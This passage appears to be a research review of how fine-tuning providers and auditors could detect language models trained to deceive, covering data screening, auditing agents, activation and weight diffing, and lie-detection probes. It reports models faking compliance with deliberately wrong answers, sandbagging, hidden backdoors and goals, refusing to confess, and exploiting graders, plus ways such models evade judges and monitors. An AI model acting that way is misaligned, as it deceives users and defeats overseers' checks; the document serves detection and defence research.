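Microsoft's documentation describes checks before and after training. Before a job starts, Microsoft screens the training data for four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. The job fails if the data exceed a set level of severity. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment. The content safety evaluators in Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators* cover the same four categories. Polite falsehoods about geography don't fall into any of them,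 so neither check would catch them.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company tests all fine-tuned models in 13 categories. Most of these are also categories in the moderation endpoint, but the test adds advice, propaganda and two kinds of sensitive data, and drops four others, including graphic violence and ordinary harassment. "Advice" is the most relevant addition, since advice that breaks OpenAI's policies might include dangerous medical claims. But OpenAI's description of the category doesn't mention accuracy.

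OpenAI has also deployed classifiers that monitor requests to GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI warns it and may eventually cut off its access. The restrictions OpenAI describes for individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. This kind of monitoring is meant to detect users who ask for something dangerous, which the users of a deceptive chatbot don't do.

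The published categories may not fully describe providers' checks. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file even though the public moderation endpoint had checked every example and flagged none. According to the error message, the file either contained too many examples that violated the usage policies or was meant to produce outputs that did. This is one customer's account, and readers can't tell what was in the file, but it suggests that OpenAI uses a stricter or different check for training files, and that the check may consider the file as a whole.

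### The limits of judging examples one at a time

As Egler and colleagues discuss, published tests have got harmful training sets past screening that judges each example alone.

Deceptive training data is hard to detect even if the screening tool can recognise false statements. Ordinary datasets also contain mistakes, because people copy old figures, misread documents and mistype dates, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of bad intent. A deceptive dataset often differs in the pattern of its errors, which isn't visible in a single example.

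Suppose a company uploads 1,000 training examples, 50 of them about one product, and a fact-checker finds 20 false answers. That 2% error rate might seem tolerable. But if the errors were spread at random, about one would concern that product, so if 15 do, chance is not a believable explanation. Sorting the errors by subject reveals this pattern, which judging each one separately would miss.

This comparison doesn't prove deception either, since the company may have taken all its answers about that product from an outdated manual. But the comparison gives the provider a specific question to ask the customer and a subject on which to test the finished model. Following up on such patterns requires an audit rather than a filter.

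In reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider would also need to inspect the customer's grader, because the prompts alone would reveal little about whether the training rewards true answers.

Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a person to review. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-crafted examples. Someone who knows the subject could read that many in an afternoon and would probably notice false statements that a content filter would pass. Human review works less well for a dataset about a company's own products or procedures, because an outside reviewer may have no way to check the answers.

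### Judges that mistake a fake answer for a real one

An experiment on harmful requests gives some reason to doubt that a capable language model would do better than a fixed list of categories, even though it has broad knowledge and can assess what an answer claims. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied answers that appear harmful but are deliberately wrong, such as an unworkable recipe for a dangerous substance. They call giving such answers strategic dishonesty.

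The researchers first gave more than 80 models a choice between three responses to a harmful request: refusing, complying, or pretending to comply by giving a false answer. Many models chose to pretend, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The researchers could not explain why the models differed. They found no reliable relationship with general capability (r = 0.21, p = 0.18), and whether a model reasoned before answering made no significant difference. A model's tendency to lie on the MASK honesty benchmark didn't predict its choice either.

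The second experiment tested whether automated judges could recognise fake answers. The researchers instructed each model to write a response that seemed harmful but was safe and flawed, discarded the refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges. Six were classifiers or fine-tuned judges, including the original Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The other two, JailbreakBench and StrongReject, were sets of instructions that the researchers ran on GPT-5 mini.

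The fake answers misled all eight judges. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived every judge. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to flag very little, so it also misses a lot of real harm. The failures of StrongReject and HarmScore are more informative because both were designed to separate willingness to answer from accuracy.

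The judges flagged false answers because those answers looked harmful. The mistake that matters for a deceptive chatbot is the reverse, in which a filter lets false answers through because they look harmless. In both cases, the judge classifies the text by how it looks and misses the false content. The results don't show how well the same judges would do on everyday facts. A language model can recognise a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower far more easily than a subtle mistake in a chemical procedure, so the experiment is a better guide to specialist subjects than to everyday ones.

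Probes on the models' activations did much better than the judges. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of honest and dishonest statements about simple facts, then applied them to three models with about 32 billion weights each. As a control, they used answers to harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following:

| Model | Fake harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged by mistake |
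|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 32B | 99.6% | 4.8% |

These figures alone can't show that the probes detected dishonesty. Every fake answer was about something harmful and every control answer was harmless, so a probe that had only learned to recognise dangerous subjects would have produced the same figures.

The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the subject was always harmful and the answers were easy to check. They used EvilMath, a set of school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics, and told the models to answer harmful questions with strategic dishonesty. They looked only at problems that a model had solved in a harmless version, so a wrong answer was probably deliberate. They compared the probe with GPT-5, which read each model's written reasoning and answer and judged whether the model was deceiving.

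The table gives F1 scores for all eight models. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the detection rate. If a detector finds 80% of the deceptive answers and half of its alarms are correct, its F1 score is 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 62%.

| Model | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 32B | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
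| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron 14B | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron 7B | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3 32B, the probe flagged 99.9% of the fake harmful answers but scored only 73.3% on the harder test. The second score probably better reflects how well the probe separates dishonest from honest answers on the same kind of subject. Both methods did badly on the small models, possibly because small models make more accidental mistakes, which a lie detector should not flag.

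GPT-5 did about as well as the probe when it could read the model's reasoning. The researchers think this is because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive. A website visitor usually doesn't see this reasoning, and a filter that receives only the final answer can't check it. The probes also depended on the reasoning to some extent. Panfilov and colleagues found that they gave no meaningful signal for models whose written reasoning didn't match what they did.

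In a further test that comes close to deceptive fine-tuning, the researchers trained QwQ 32B to answer harmful mathematics problems wrongly and harmless ones accurately, so that it needed no instruction to deceive. The model often treated the harmful problems as ordinary mathematics and answered them correctly, but the probe could still tell its deceptive answers from its honest ones. This result is encouraging, though it covers only one model and a narrow kind of question. A filter that reads only the output has no access to the internal activations that the probe uses.

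### Automated fact-checking as a filter

A fact-checking filter would have to check every claim in every answer, as in the earlier example with the date. It splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each one, and decides whether the evidence supports or contradicts it. Each step can fail. If each works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the filter handles about 73% of claims correctly (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

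Detecting false statements in real use is much harder than scoring the trivia experiment, where the researchers had the correct answers in advance. A deployed filter has no such answers, and high accuracy on short questions with known answers is weak evidence that it could accurately check a paragraph of medical or legal advice.

Checkers are also more likely to raise a false alarm on a long answer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. If an accurate answer contains 20 claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). To keep that chance at 5% per answer, the checker could wrongly reject only about 0.26% of true claims. A provider could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the checker rejects a claim, but then more false claims would get through.

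The cost of fact-checking also grows with the number of claims. If each claim needs one search and one judgement by a language model, a 20-claim answer needs 20 searches and 20 judgements, plus the work of splitting it up. The moderation endpoint needs only one free request. Fact-checking also delays the answer, since the checker can't assess a claim before the model has finished writing it. It is therefore more practical to check a sample of answers, or only those on subjects where a mistake would do serious harm. Checking the training data may be cheaper still, because the provider has to do it only once.

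Many claims can't be sorted into true and false. Experts may disagree about whether a product is safe at low doses, or the only relevant study may be a week old. A checker needs a third verdict, "insufficient evidence", for such claims, and somebody has to decide how the filter handles them. Blocking them all would remove much of what people ask chatbots about, including forecasts, recommendations and news. Allowing them all would help a deceiver who sticks to contested questions. Visibly labelling them as unconfirmed seems the best compromise, but users may ignore the labels, as many ignored the disclaimers in the study of compromised agents.

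Outside checkers have the most difficulty with claims for which the deploying company is the main source. If a chatbot falsely says that a product passed its last inspection, the checker may find only the company's own website, which repeats the claim. A public register of inspections would show that the claim is false. Without one, a checker that treats the website as evidence will approve the claim, and one that requires independent evidence can only report that it found none.

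A claim-by-claim check would also pass a slanted answer that cites only favourable studies. To catch this, the checker would have to look for relevant evidence the answer leaves out and judge how much of it a fair answer should include. Informed people often disagree about that, so an automated verdict would be hard to defend.

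## Can an audit before release reveal what a model was trained to do?

An audit can often reveal the subject a model was trained on, but it less reliably shows whether the training was malicious. If the training data contain an odd pattern, an auditor can ask the fine-tuned model about it and compare the answer with the original model's.

### How an auditing agent investigates a job

The auditor that Egler and colleagues built is a language model with a set of tools. It receives the training file and can question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. It chooses its own order of work, but a thorough audit includes these steps:

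1. The auditor reads training examples one at a time. A cheaper model can also go through the whole file in chunks of 100 examples and copy out suspicious lines, so that a few bad examples in a large file don't escape notice.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that an instruction that recurs in the data switches off the model's refusals.
3. It sends the same question to both models. If only the tuned model gives a harmful answer, the training probably caused the change.
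4. It runs a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as they stand or adapted to the hypothesis. Some malicious models look fairly safe on the plain version.
5. It writes up its evidence and gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested the auditor on eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Some of the malicious ones dropped their refusals under a particular instruction or exchanged harmful content in a code. Others relied on a few bad examples among many good ones, emergent misalignment, a backdoor, or traits passed on by another misaligned model. The harmless ones included one tuned on Kashmiri text and another on questions about proteins and disease. The auditor examined every model 20 times with each set of tools.

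### Why more tools didn't always help

The table shows the share of malicious audits that the auditor flagged when the researchers allowed different false positive rates:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
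| Data, questions and plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these tools and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the model was almost useless on its own, because an auditor that hasn't seen the training data doesn't know what to ask. The training data were the most useful single source of information.

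Extra tools also uncovered faults in the harmless models, and some of these were real. For example, the model tuned on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. When harmless models get high scores, the provider has to raise the threshold for flagging a model, and the audit then misses more malicious models.

Chance also explains some of the pattern. The last two rows are nearly identical at a 5% false positive rate but differ by 52 points at 1%, and the ability to run code can hardly explain that. The scores are whole numbers, so there are few thresholds to choose from, and one or two high scores among the 100 harmless audits can change which threshold meets the 1% limit.

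One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5.4%. That range is too narrow because it treats the audits as independent, when they cover only five models. If the researchers had added a sixth harmless model and the auditor had misjudged it in all 20 audits, the measured rate would have risen from 1% to 17.5% (21 in 120). The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits on which they measured the result.

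Combining audits looks more promising than adding tools. In a second version, another auditor read the reports of ten separate audits, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of malicious cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits and a final review would probably add about a tenth to the cost of a job.

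The choice of auditor also matters. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Newer models have replaced both, so a current auditor might do better. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the auditor with misleading training data, but they expect a sophisticated attacker could.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

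A provider that receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on the share of jobs that are malicious (p), the detection rate (d) and the false positive rate (f):

share of flags that are right = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

If one job in 1,000 is malicious, as in the earlier provider example, and the auditor has a 1% false positive rate, only about 5% of its flags are correct. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 1,055, about 56 of them correctly.

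If one job in 100 were malicious instead of one in 1,000, about 36% of the flags would be correct. If malicious jobs stayed at one in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing that an auditor was that accurate would take more than 5,000 audits of different harmless jobs without a false positive, and this experiment included only five harmless models.

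A flag is therefore a decent reason to look more closely at a job, but a poor reason to block the customer. A large provider could feasibly review 1,055 jobs by hand, but not 100,000, and a flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. Running the same audit again on flagged jobs would help less than one might hope, because an auditor that misreads a harmless dataset once will often misread it again.

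### Would the agent notice false answers?

All eight malicious fine-tunes were meant to produce harmful answers, and the audit tests for those. The auditor is instructed to check whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it responds harmfully to harmless ones, but not whether its answers are accurate. The benchmark consists entirely of harmful requests, which a chatbot that lies only about one product would presumably refuse as usual.

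The scoring guide can also cause the auditor to miss narrow deception. It reserves scores of 9 and 10 for severe failures and broad misalignment across several domains, while a model with concerning responses only in specific contexts gets 5 or 6. But with all the tools, the auditor reached its 1% false positive rate at an alarm threshold of 9. It could therefore discover that a chatbot misstates one product's safety record, follow the guide correctly, and still give a score too low to raise an alarm.

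In the experiment, the auditor gave high risk scores to the harmless model tuned on proteins and disease because it classified the training data as containing false medical information. This one result suggests that a provider that told its auditor to look for falsehoods could get more false alarms on specialist data, unless the auditor had reliable sources to check.

Access to the original model should help an auditor when that model already answers correctly. If it gives the right dates for historical events and the fine-tuned model gives wrong ones, the auditor needs only a few questions to find the discrepancy. The comparison is much less useful for questions about a company's own products, because the original model may have no information about them and honest fine-tuning is meant to change its answers.

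### Finding the subject from outside

An auditor without the training data has to work out which subject the training affected. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed a method for this that needs only the two models' answers and the probabilities of their most likely tokens. They studied models trained to insert chosen content whenever they perform one kind of task. For example, a model might name a particular country whenever it writes a short poem. The task itself triggers the behavior, so there is no secret phrase for an auditor to find, as with a chatbot that misleads on one topic.

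The method first gives both models the same prompts and partial answers from 141 kinds of task, and measures how much their predictions differ. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the KL divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

For example, the original model might complete "the product" with "failed" 90% of the time and "passed" 10% of the time, while the tuned model does the reverse. M is then 50% for each word, and the divergence is about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models had the same probabilities and about 0.69 if they never produced the same word.

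The method then takes the three tasks with the largest average divergence and collects 90 answers to each from both models. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. This second stage is necessary because harmless training also changes a model's predictions.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 manipulated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and it named the right task for 56. Many of the others had barely learned the behaviour. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it named the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 harmless models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries.

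These results depend on the list of tasks including the affected one. When the researchers left it off, the method passed 100 of the 108 manipulated models as clean. Checking every task on the list for repeated phrases did not solve the problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 harmless models.

The method flags repeated wording, whether it is true or false. It might catch a chatbot that always claims a product "passed every inspection", but it would probably miss the tuned trivia models, whose wrong answers differ from question to question. An honest company chatbot would also repeat new phrases about its products, so the auditor would have to check whether the phrases are true.

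### Reading the subject from activations

Someone who can run both models and read their internals may not need a list of subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the tuned model's:

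δⱼ = average tuned activation at token j − average original activation at token j

One method of reading the difference translated it into the tokens it most resembled. The other added a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words about cooking, and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

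The researchers gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both models up to five questions. They tested it on 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of these models had learned false facts, so the test is closer to deceptive fine-tuning than Egler and colleagues' test is. The agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

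For the models trained on false facts, however, naming the topic was enough to count as a success. Higher grades required specific facts from the training, and the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on only 30% of all 33 models. It would typically find that a model had learned about baking, but miss that it had learned to bake at the wrong temperature. Knowing the topic is still useful. If a company downloaded a model for general customer service and found strong traces of a particular drug or election, it would know which answers to check.

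Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject even when it processes unrelated text. The traces largely disappeared when the training data covered a broader range of subjects, and ordinary chat training left few or none. A model trained to deceive users only about a target topic learns from truthful answers on other subjects as well as false ones on the target, so it may leave a fainter trace than most of the models in this test.

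### Reading the subject from weights

Comparing weights doesn't require any text that happens to bring out the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each of the original model's output matrices from the tuned model's and split the result into simple parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W(tuned) − W(original) = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction that the new weights add to the activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The parts with the largest σ are the main changes from fine-tuning. If the trainer used LoRA, ΔW is the product BA, so an adapter of rank 8 has at most eight parts per matrix.

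Their method then monitors the model during ordinary use, recording how closely its activations line up with each important direction. It flags any input whose alignment with a direction falls outside the range seen so far. False alarms become rarer over time because, after n inputs, a typical new input has at most about a 2 in n chance of setting a record high or low for a given direction.

In nine set-ups with backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers that involved the trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. These backdoors mostly depended on unusual phrases. Three models that researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, are a closer parallel to models that deceive users about a topic. In these, the method detected 36% to 95% of questions about the forgotten subject, depending on the model.

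The monitor flags individual inputs, so it can't detect a problem until someone asks about the affected subject. But Zhong and Raghunathan also used the same directions to study commercial models without waiting for suspicious inputs. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and confirmed some of these in the published training data of one model, OLMo.

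Until recently, researchers had tested each of these methods on different models and with different measures. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared them on the same versions of Qwen3.5 4B, which contained five kinds of backdoor. The subject of the question triggered two of these backdoors. One model mentioned whales in 79% of its answers about classical music, and another described Elon Musk negatively whenever he came up.

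Each method ranked about 72,000 words, and the researchers checked how high it placed a word that described the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick and not a detector, because they knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice a word such as "whale" among the top ten. A false answer may have no telltale word, since "passed" and "1899" look suspicious only to someone who knows the facts.

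The study included control models trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, the methods ranked words like "illegal" and "harmful" highly. In the LoRA version, they ranked these words just as highly for the control, which had no backdoor. An auditor could therefore infer the topic of the training from the words, but not whether anyone had tampered with the model. Each individual method also failed in at least one test when the model was trained to evade detection.

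*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites similarly uneven results from earlier work on finding triggers. A method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, but a trained weight reader recovered none of 100 triggers.

The provider of a fine-tuning API can use all of these comparisons because it has both the original and the fine-tuned model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use them if the original is also public and the publisher has truthfully said which model it is. Without the original, the accuracy of Zhong and Raghunathan's detection method ranged from perfect on some models to nearly chance on others.

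### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. In another 2025 game, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

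Such games show what skilled people can find, but they are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer. The players also know that something is wrong with the model. Egler and colleagues point out that a provider doesn't know whether anything is wrong, so it has to worry about false alarms as well as missed attacks.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of these come close to deceptive fine-tuning, namely inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right:

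| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

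The agent did worse with the last two tools, and transcripts of its work show likely reasons. Models with shifted activations often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. With Petri, it tended to pursue possible problems that Petri flagged instead of exploring on its own. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to use it. For example, one tool's output pointed to the format of programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

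Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Deceptive fine-tuning of the kind Vaugrante and colleagues studied also uses examples, so the lower figure may better indicate how often an audit would detect it.

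Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false positives. An agent with ten guesses might well report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model too, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama has quirks of its own.

Making a model write the user's side of a conversation may be an easy way to look for topic-specific deception. In one case the agent audited, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version. A chatbot trained to misstate a product's safety record might similarly invent customers who ask about that product. However, some fine-tuning computes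 the loss only on the answers, which would make the model less likely to reproduce the questions.

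## Can lies be detected from a model's activations, reasoning or answers to questions?

An auditor who has found what subject a model was trained on still has to work out whether its answers on that subject are false, which is hard when only the deploying company knows the truth. Lie detectors are meant to solve this problem by using information stored in the model. Current detectors work fairly well on models prompted to lie, but much less well on those trained to.

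### How a linear probe works

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of activations, h, which usually contains thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h had just two numbers, (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the score about 0.73. To train the probe, researchers record activations from honest and dishonest replies, then adjust w and b, but not the model's own weights, until dishonest replies score high and honest ones low.

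The best-known example is from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They paired the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases. An answer's score is the average of the probe's scores across its tokens. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless answers, they reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive ones.

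*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of each answer's average score. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been lower and flagged more than 1% of harmless answers.

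### What a probe may detect instead of deception

A probe learns whatever separates honest from dishonest replies in its training data. If every dishonest reply came after an instruction to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the dishonesty.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with role-play. They had three models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant.

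In the easiest test, the false answers came with the character's prompt and the true ones with a neutral prompt, so a probe could succeed just by telling the prompts apart. A harder version put both answers after the character's prompt. Another test paired simple questions with a formatting rule that the correct answer broke and the wrong answer followed. The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

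| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
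| The same kind of statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.170 is far worse than guessing. The probe usually scored the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because that answer followed the instruction.

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included cases where the truth and the instruction conflicted, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained no such characters. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

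Some probes also treated probable answers as honest. Deceptive fine-tuning makes false answers probable, so a probe with this fault would tend to miss the lies that the model was trained to tell. Von Klinski and colleagues used prompts to induce all their characters, so we don't know how well the new probe would work on a model trained to lie.

### Two collections of dishonest models

In November 2025, two groups published broader tests. Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies. Its trained models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Some assume the user is a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Others do badly on a reading test when a certain kind of phrase appears.

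According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that two types of lie detector performed close to chance in many settings. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other asks the model dozens of unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and checks the replies for a pattern that suggests it lied.

Detectors did especially badly when it was impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. For example, if a model says it doesn't know the user's gender, nothing in the conversation contradicts it. A wrong answer on a reading test looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or had learned to underperform. A deceptive chatbot's false answers are often just as hard to identify from the transcript.

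Anthropic's evaluation used its own models. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied five situations, and for each gave some evidence that the model had the correct information:

| What the model was dishonest about | Model | Evidence that it had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, when its assigned role favoured a falsehood | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It answered correctly without the pressure |
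| Multiple-choice questions, when the user seemed to intend harm | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It answered neutral versions correctly |
| Mathematics, when a password was missing | Fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It answered correctly with the password |
| A secret instruction | Fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It followed the instruction |
| A goal it had learned in training | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 | Other ways of prompting brought out signs of the goal |

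The researchers didn't let any detector learn from labelled examples of these particular lies. This restriction is realistic because a provider won't have examples of a lie it doesn't yet know about.

The simplest detection method was to quote the conversation back to the model and ask whether it contained false statements, which achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. First training the model on honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 0.88. Probes and other activation-based methods did worse than these simple approaches.

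The same training also raised the models' average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and a prompt encouraging honesty raised it further to 65%.

A deceptive chatbot could be harder to catch than these tuned models. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues point out that the models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently in other contexts, including when asked to judge a transcript. The evidence of what the models knew is also weaker for the password case. When the researchers had that model write the user's next message, the imagined user called the solution wrong after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones.

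### Why more examples of lies may not help

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested, with Gemma 3 models, whether training detectors on a model's own lies instead of artificial ones would improve them. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't close the gap.

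The detectors seem to have learned to recognise particular types of lie. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, because both involve pretending to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A provider therefore can't assume that a detector trained on false trivia would recognise a false safety record.

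Some of the labels may also have been wrong, since about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. Labelling errors are a problem for detectors and for the tests that measure them. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabelled answers in one setting of Liars' Bench.

Large models did much better without any special training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether a conversation contained a lie. Models of all sizes judged better when the question was about "the assistant" than when it was "Did you lie?". However, the lies in this dataset were mostly told under pressure from a prompt, and the transcript often shows that pressure, which users of a fine-tuned chatbot would not see.

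### A lie or a changed belief?

Cooney and colleagues' summary of *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, so the model's answer is a lie if it still has the information that the sky is blue. But training may have replaced that information, or may have taught the model a reflex that doesn't draw on any stored fact.

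A user cannot tell whether a model is lying or has learned a false answer in place of the true one. If training has replaced the true answer, as it did for some facts in the *Knowingly Wrong* experiment, there is no lie to detect, and the model would repeat the falsehood even if it were made perfectly honest.

Some models in everyday use also seem to retain correct information even when they answer falsely. In a paper that Marks and Nanda (2026) co-wrote, Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answered correctly. The correct answers suggest that the developer's training suppressed the information without removing it. These models are a closer parallel to topic-selective deception than most laboratory models, because their falsehoods concern particular subjects and nobody designed them to test lie detectors.

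Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector may therefore have failed on such models because there was no lie to detect, or succeeded by detecting something other than lying.

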